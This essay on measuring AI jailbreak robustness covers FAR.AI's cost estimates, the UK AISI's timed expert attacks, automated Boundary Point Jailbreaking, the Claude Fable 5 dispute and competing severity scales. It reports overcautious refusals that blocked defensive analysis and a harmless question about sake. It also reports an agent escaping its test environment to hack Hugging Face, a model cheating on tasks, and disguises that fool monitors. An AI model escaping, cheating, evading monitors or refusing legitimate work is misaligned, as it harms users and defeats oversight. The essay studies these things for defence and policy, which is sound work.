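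This method puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $206. If the attacker skips the quick test and runs every combination on 103 requests, the estimate rises to $954, about 40 times the $24 from the simple division. The order of the models is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

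The cost of breaking a model also depends on what the provider charges. If a company halved its fees, its model would appear half as robust, although the same attacks would work just as often. The estimate leaves out the labour of building the toolkit and the risk that the provider notices and closes the account. The share of combinations that work is therefore a better measure of the safeguards, while the dollar figure is closer to what an attacker cares about.

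### What "more than $14,000" means

The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than about $14,000. If none of *n* combinations works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so an attacker would need to try at least *n*/3 combinations on average, though the first one could succeed.

The bound depends heavily on how much the team tested. If the team had tried twice as many combinations and again found nothing, the bound would have doubled with no change in the models. The team also lists the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where it found no universal jailbreaks either. The bound therefore can't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break, or how much harder they are to break than the others.

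The automated evaluators may have hidden some jailbreaks. Members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked those where they disagreed with the evaluators. They found that the evaluators had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If the errors were evenly spread, a combination would need to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the evaluators missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the threshold. The errors can't be that even, because ten combinations passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it seems.

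Missed successes are less likely to explain the results of the two strongest models. The labellers hand-labelled 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are closely related to those two, and after the second look counted none as jailbroken.

A bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they call dynamic, because searching against a live target for every request would have been too expensive. Some combinations include a follow-up message, but its wording is fixed in advance. The team acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The test is therefore least informative about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where an attacker would most need them.

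### A minimum standard and newer models

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered combination of the components should reliably get a model to give practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The standard only covers attacks that publicly described defences can stop, so a model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide. It doesn't certify that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

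A modest standard like this is useful because failing it is hard to excuse. It will become less informative if developers prepare specifically for the 67 components. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses. This was responsible, but it means that a better score on the same components may not reflect better resistance to new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise both the standard and the tests.

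A newer model isn't always better defended. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology jailbreaks that the expert found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. The expert found no jailbreaks in the two strongest models or in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

For models released since July, other measures are more informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. FAR.AI's July test could not have shown that improvement, because Sol already had the best possible result. Gray Swan reports single-attempt rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but converting them into prices would require knowing the cost of an attempt and roughly how the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

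### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. The forbidden information that the jailbreak extracts has to be about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI needed ten minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

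The two figures measure different work. The ten minutes covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, but not the time its inventor spent developing it. For the second model, the expert had to develop a new attack. The result is good evidence that the later safeguards stopped the known attacks, but it doesn't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times as hard. If someone published the new attack, the next attacker might again need only ten minutes.

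Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric" and gives examples of how much it varies. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and five hours. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much each company has invested in safeguards, and to which topics and models it protects. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Progress on safeguards has been much slower for models with open weights.

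By late November 2026, AISI had not listed a second trends report in its posts, so the newer figures come from tests of individual models. These tests concern cyberattacks, so their figures can't simply extend the series on biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

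AISI had similar results with GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to do as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

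FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At $300 an hour, six hours of a specialist's time would cost $1,800, far less than $14,000. These results are compatible because AISI's attackers could adapt to what they saw, and OpenAI had changed its safeguards by the time FAR.AI tested them. However, they show that "more than $14,000" applies to an attacker who tries fixed combinations, and that a skilled person might find a cheaper route.

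A large effort by the defender doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to break. OpenAI's long automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 is evidence of the company's effort, but an attacker needs only one weakness that the search missed.

Expert time may also become a less useful unit because programs are taking over some of the work. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. It is one of the adaptive attacks that Timm and colleagues left out. Experts spend time building such a tool once, and each new target then requires mostly computing time and fees.

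### Effort over a long conversation

Effort can also mean the number of turns it takes to make a model fail. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after treatment, and Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, apply the same methods to conversations. They asked nine models factual questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and then challenged the answer up to eight times, for instance by claiming that experts disagreed. They counted a model's first wrong answer as its failure.

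The hazard *h*(*t*) is the chance that a model fails at turn *t* if it has held out until then. The chance that it survives beyond turn *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

If a model has a 10% chance of failing at each turn, given that it has not failed already, it will fail in 57% of eight-turn conversations (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). Another model might fail at the first turn in 57% of conversations and never fail later. Both have the same overall failure rate, but an attacker needs many more turns on average to break the first model.

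Li and colleagues analyzed 36,951 turns and found that an abrupt change of subject or style from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard of failure. More total change over a conversation went with a lower hazard, which they interpret as a sign that the models adapt. It could also be a selection effect. If abrupt changes cause failures, the conversations that survive many of them will tend to be those where the model was most certain of its answer.

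These failures are lapses in accuracy, not jailbreaks, so the numbers don't measure how long a model would keep refusing a request for malware. But testers could use the same method to measure that by counting the first harmful answer as the failure. The method would also work for measuring expert time, because it can account for attackers who give up. If a participant leaves Anthropic's bounty after 20 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, we know that finding one would take that person more than 20 hours. Averaging only the successful attempts would discard this information and make the system look easier to break than it is.

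### What a price leaves out

An estimate of what it costs to break a model needs a date, because the cost can change even when the model doesn't. It falls when someone publishes an attack method or builds a tool, and it can rise again when the provider blocks the attack. The cost doesn't recover this way for a model with open weights, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

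The people who use a jailbreak may also not have paid to find it. If one person spends $14,000 and shares the result with 1,000 others, the cost is about $14 each. An attacker who only needs a capable model will also choose the one that is cheapest to break, so the strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 offer little protection against an attacker who can do the same thing with Grok 4.5. Strong safeguards matter most when the best-defended model has abilities that the others lack.

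None of these prices measures the harm an attacker could do. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and practical, but not whether they were correct or would help someone build a weapon. They think, citing recent research, that the errors jailbreaks used to introduce are disappearing in more capable models. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Severity scales are meant to measure potential harm separately.

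Whether a jailbreak is too expensive depends on the attacker's goal. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness, only a cost high enough to deter realistic attackers. This argument works well for crimes committed for profit, since a fraudster who expects to earn $100 from a scam won't spend $200 on a jailbreak. It is much less reassuring for weapons of mass casualty, because a group that wants to kill thousands of people may well be able and willing to spend $14,000.

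Making models harder to break can still delay misuse. AISI expects that models with any given dangerous ability will become cheaper to develop, which will make it harder to ensure that all of them have safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which anyone can easily misuse that ability, and governments and companies can use the delay to prepare other defences.

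## What should robustness mean, and is it improving?

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had a dispute over a single jailbreak, and a widely used model went offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic later confirmed that researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. But it disagreed with the government about how much this mattered, which depends on what robustness means.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

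According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. A jailbreak broad enough to defeat Fable's filters could therefore give the public something close to Mythos.

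On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

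The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS adds that other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, and that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". In a statement that day, which Willison quotes, Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

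Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers' examples may not be the worst it could produce. Finding a flaw is also easier for a model that has been told where to look, and Anthropic doesn't say how much help the other models had.

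The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government's decision doesn't show that it had come to agree with Anthropic about the jailbreak, because Anthropic had blocked it by then.

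### What the filters were meant to stop

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that are in this margin or are ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gets a whole class of dangerous help. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

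In July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the filters should block. It prohibits uses that help attackers much more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. Fable 5 should also block "high-risk dual use", which covers work that security professionals do legitimately but that closely resembles an attack, such as developing exploits. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin. Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through.

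By this list, most of the Amazon findings seem low-risk. The exploit code is harder to classify, because Anthropic calls everything in the report routine defensive work but its list treats exploit development as high-risk. The filters may therefore have let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop, although that particular output was available elsewhere. This would be a failure if robustness is judged by the rules, but not if it is judged by what attackers gained.

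### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic also published a draft scale of jailbreak severity that it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

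Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for work at the level of a domain expert, or help that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
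- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential may get 0.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could give expert hackers valuable help but require so much careful prompting that few of them could use it. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the results that work.

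The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic treats this level as a minimum, so the grader may raise it but not lower it. A grader might raise it if a narrow technique had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

If the capability gain is 0, however, the grader stops there and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial and the jailbreak would have received a higher level. If a jailbroken model produced the same finding today, the gain and the level would both be 0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The level would be 0 even if the jailbreak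 were public, easy to use and effective on many other flaws that scanners also detect.

If Anthropic's tests of other models were sound, the Amazon findings would probably also be CJS-0. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side, but it couldn't have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain itself.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense when deciding how urgently to fix it, but is a poor way to track danger over time. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week and attackers jailbreak both. If graders count each model as an existing tool when they assess the other, they will conclude that neither jailbreak adds any capability, even though attackers can now do things that were impossible a week earlier. A developer could also get lower severity scores because its competitors had weak safeguards.

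### Other scales

CNAS proposed four axes of its own a few days before Anthropic's draft. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, though depth matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. The CNAS scale also covers every kind of harm, while Anthropic's covers only cyber harms.

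0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier scheme that takes nearly the opposite approach to capability gain. It scores a jailbreak higher the more models it breaks, whereas Anthropic's scale may score an output lower because ten models could all produce it. The two schemes suit different purposes, since the number of affected models shows how many companies have something to fix but not whether any of the models revealed something new.

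In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The proposal follows the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual standard for rating software flaws. One significant difference is that a score based on capability gain can fall because attackers have found another way in, whereas a basic CVSS score doesn't, since it depends on the flaw itself.

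The Frontier Model Forum may be better placed than Anthropic to create a common standard, because its members include OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among its partners. The Forum's involvement also makes it harder for one company to write the rules for itself. But the Forum is a non-profit that the industry supports, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also members, so the companies whose models fail would still have a large say in how to measure the failures.

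### Developers grading their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate severity. Fear of lawsuits may strengthen this incentive, since a written record of a serious risk could later help someone prove negligence.

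Their evidence is mostly their own experience as testers. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave recalls reporting what FAR.AI considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer and hearing that a fix was "not on our roadmap". Another developer treated the same kind of output as a top-priority emergency. This shows that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks inconsistently, but not which of the two was wrong.

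Anthropic's rule that graders can't lower the provisional level offers some protection, but a developer can still get a low grade by giving the capability gain a 0, which ends the scoring. An outsider may not have the access or expertise to challenge that score.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a company that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and have to include the case in published statistics. Under CNAS's plan, two government agencies, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would instead reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry.

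That would have addressed the main factual question about Fable 5 before anyone withdrew the model. The government isn't a neutral grader either, since people are more likely to blame it for an attack it failed to prevent than for an unnecessary restriction. Publishing the grounds for each score would help whoever does the grading, although some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

### Five meanings of robustness

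Under the strictest definition, a robust model never produces forbidden output, whatever anyone types. Most jailbreak benchmarks use this definition and count every forbidden answer as a failure. The best argument for it is that testers don't have to guess who the attackers are or what they already know. But Anthropic thinks no model can probably be made fully robust. CNAS's explanation is that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, so it will always be wrong about some requests the examples didn't cover.

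A second meaning is that a successful attack takes more time or money than an attacker would spend. FAR.AI's leaderboard and the UK AI Security Institute's timed tests help estimate how much an attack takes. This standard is achievable and matches how people judge locks and safes, but it requires assumptions about attackers' resources and methods.

Anthropic's severity scale is closer to a third meaning of robustness, that breaking the model gives an attacker no real added capability. This is the most direct measure of the harm a jailbreak contributes, and it gives developers a reason not to block information that anyone can find. Jailbreaking can also make a model less capable, which limits that harm. But The Cognitive Revolution cites newer Anthropic research that found almost no such loss, known as the jailbreak tax, in recent models. Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't rely on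 the tax for safety.

For agents, robustness can mean obeying the right party. OpenAI has tried to train this with its instruction hierarchy, and Google DeepMind has tried to measure it with tests that use harmless tool calls. Under this definition, evaluators don't have to decide whether an action is dangerous, because an agent shouldn't send even a harmless email on a stranger's orders. But a model that obeys a criminal who has built an application with it would also count as robust, unless the model developer's rules forbid what the criminal wants.

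Finally, consistency benchmarks measure whether a model behaves the same way under ordinary variation, such as typos and paraphrases. Such variation affects every user, including the large majority who never attack the model. Consistency on its own is useless as a test of safeguards, since a model that explains how to make a bomb however the request is worded is perfectly consistent.

### One model, five verdicts

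Suppose testers examine an invented coding assistant called Heron and get these results.

| Meaning of robustness | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never produces forbidden output | Experts get forbidden answers to 20 of 200 requests | Not robust |
| Costs more to break than an attacker would pay | The cheapest known jailbreak costs $2,000 | Depends on the attacker |
| Adds no real capability | A free model answers the same 20 requests equally well | Robust |
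| Obeys the right party | Follows planted instructions in 30 of 100 emails | Not robust |
| Behaves consistently | Typos lower its accuracy by one percentage point | Robust |

A rival model might give a forbidden answer to only one of the 200 requests, but that answer could describe an attack method that no other tool provides. The rival would then rank above Heron by the first meaning of robustness and below it by the third.

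If Heron's developer adds a filter that blocks all 20 answers, the model becomes more robust under the first meaning but not the third, because those answers gave attackers nothing new. If the filter also blocks legitimate debugging, Heron's users are worse off. This is roughly what happened to Fable 5, if Anthropic's account of the outputs is right.

The opposite can happen when a developer improves a model. Suppose the next version of Heron is much better at hacking than any free model but has the same filters and leaks answers to the same 20 requests. Its forbidden-answer rate hasn't changed, but the leaked answers may now be dangerous. A more capable model may therefore need stronger safeguards.

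The cost of breaking a model and the capability it adds belong in the same calculation. For an attacker who cares about profit, a jailbreak is worthwhile only if

value of the jailbroken model − value of the best alternative > cost of the jailbreak

Paying $2,000 to jailbreak Heron is worthwhile for a fraudster who could earn $5,000 with it and nothing without it. If the fraudster could earn the same amount with a free model, even a $10 jailbreak would be a waste of money. Heron's developer could then truthfully say that its model added nothing to the crime, but the fraud would still happen with the free model, and the victim may be no better off.

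### Why refusals are a poor stand-in for safety

Most of the tests behind these verdicts check for refusals or forbidden answers, and a refusal can be a misleading sign of safety. Rando and colleagues also criticise counting every non-refusal as a successful attack. This practice has become more misleading because OpenAI now trains models to give "safe completions", which respond to a dangerous request but leave out the dangerous part. In an example from The Cognitive Revolution, a request for help building explosives gets a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. A test that checks for a cooperative opening would record this as a jailbreak.

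A model can also refuse reliably and still have weak safeguards. Without a jailbreak, the models in FAR.AI's test refused practically every request that stated a malicious purpose, but once jailbroken, they answered these requests almost as readily as requests that didn't mention a purpose. Gleave suggests that developers may not bother to train against stated intent because an attacker can leave it out. He considers this a missed opportunity, since intent is harder to hide over a long project than in a single question.

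Refusing too much can even reduce safety. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Gleave, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model in its investigation because closed models refused to help with the defensive analysis. A refusal benchmark might have counted those refusals as successes. In a less serious case, Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, and it treated the question as a biological risk and passed it to a weaker model.

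The Hugging Face incident also involved a danger that refusal tests don't cover, because no user had asked the agent to attack anyone. Artificial Analysis mentions recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but its Safety Index, which it calls a first step, measures only which requests models refuse and answer. Gray Swan tests agents' conduct separately, by counting how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, which neither its refusal rate nor its resistance to jailbreaks would have revealed.

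Refusal rates are still useful for some purposes. They are easy to measure and repeat, and a refusal is usually the right answer to requests with almost no legitimate use, such as requests for ransomware. Refusal rates become less informative as more of a model's work is in areas where the same request could come from an attacker or a defender.

### Is the field making progress?

The title of Rando and colleagues' paper states that research on attacks and defences for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress", but in the text they warn only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They reason that researchers still haven't solved the much simpler problem of defending against tiny changes to pictures, and that work on language models lacks even the clear definitions that made that problem measurable.

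They also argue that current defences have no principled foundation. Developers train models on known or simulated attacks, add filters, or alter the input at random, and none of these methods yields a system whose security anyone can analyse formally. Meanwhile, researchers have begun to assume a more powerful attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier could change only the picture, whereas a person with a language model's weights can retrain the model or delete parts of it. The attack succeeds if the model still provides the harmful information, even if its other abilities are damaged.

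The main evidence against their conclusion is that some models have become much harder to break. The time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to break a model rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. In FAR.AI's July test, two of the four models withstood the attacks, while the other two were broken for under $300 each. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would now need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. However, some specialists have been much faster. CNAS writes that, according to Anthropic's report on Fable 5, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days.

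Gleave worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and for most of that time was convinced the problem was unsolvable. In The Cognitive Revolution, he now says that defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed help over many turns. An attack on an image classifier needs only one wrong label, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand the goal and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Models also tend to reveal in their written reasoning what they are about to do, and another model can read that reasoning.

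Longer attacks could favour the defender because each turn gives a monitor another chance to catch the attacker. If that chance is 5% per turn and the turns are independent, the attacker gets through 50 turns undetected only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). In practice the turns aren't independent, because a disguise that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again. Gleave also warns that adding monitors helps less if they all rely on the same signals inside the model.

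Gleave limits the claim to this kind of attack. He is more pessimistic about dual-use requests, particularly in cybersecurity. A company can block most questions about dangerous biology without losing many customers, but malicious code often looks like ordinary code, and AI companies earn much of their money from programming. He also excludes open-weight models. FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight model and broken each one within a few hours. Its *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that attackers with little skill could break DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged.

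### Where the two views conflict

Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote in August 2026 that the safeguards on leading models "are not robust". This is consistent with Gleave's optimism, because robustness means different things in the two statements. Experts can still find jailbreaks, so the models fail the strictest standard, but finding one takes more effort than it used to.

Much of Rando and colleagues' argument is compatible with attacks becoming more difficult, because a model can become harder to break without anyone being able to prove how hard it is. Their concerns about attackers who retrain models also match Gleave's experience with open-weight models. Their criticism of evaluations applies to the evidence of progress too, because every estimate of how hard a model is to break depends on the attacks somebody thought to try. CNAS points out how quickly these estimates can change. The UK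 AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking only a month after Anthropic reported red teaming that found no universal jailbreak.

The two sides do disagree about whether language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. Rando and colleagues think they are, because attackers have many more options. Gleave thinks the attacker's task is harder in one important respect, because a long harmful conversation gives monitors something to detect. The results for the best-defended commercial models support Gleave's view, but only for attackers who have to go through the developer's service.

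They also disagree about what progress requires. Rando and colleagues doubt that the field can advance much without more clearly defined problems and defences that researchers can analyse. Gleave treats the remaining work on misuse mostly as engineering and coordination between companies. If safeguards keep getting harder to break, Gleave will have been right that developers can improve them considerably without first agreeing on a definition.

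Some of the apparent improvement may come from blocking more legitimate requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and made the filters stricter after the Amazon report. Anthropic's filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence of real progress, because they held up well in a bounty programme while refusing very little ordinary traffic. The claim that the field has made no progress is therefore too strong for closed models with good filters, but it is much easier to defend for open-weight models and for the goal of guaranteeing that a model will never produce a forbidden answer.
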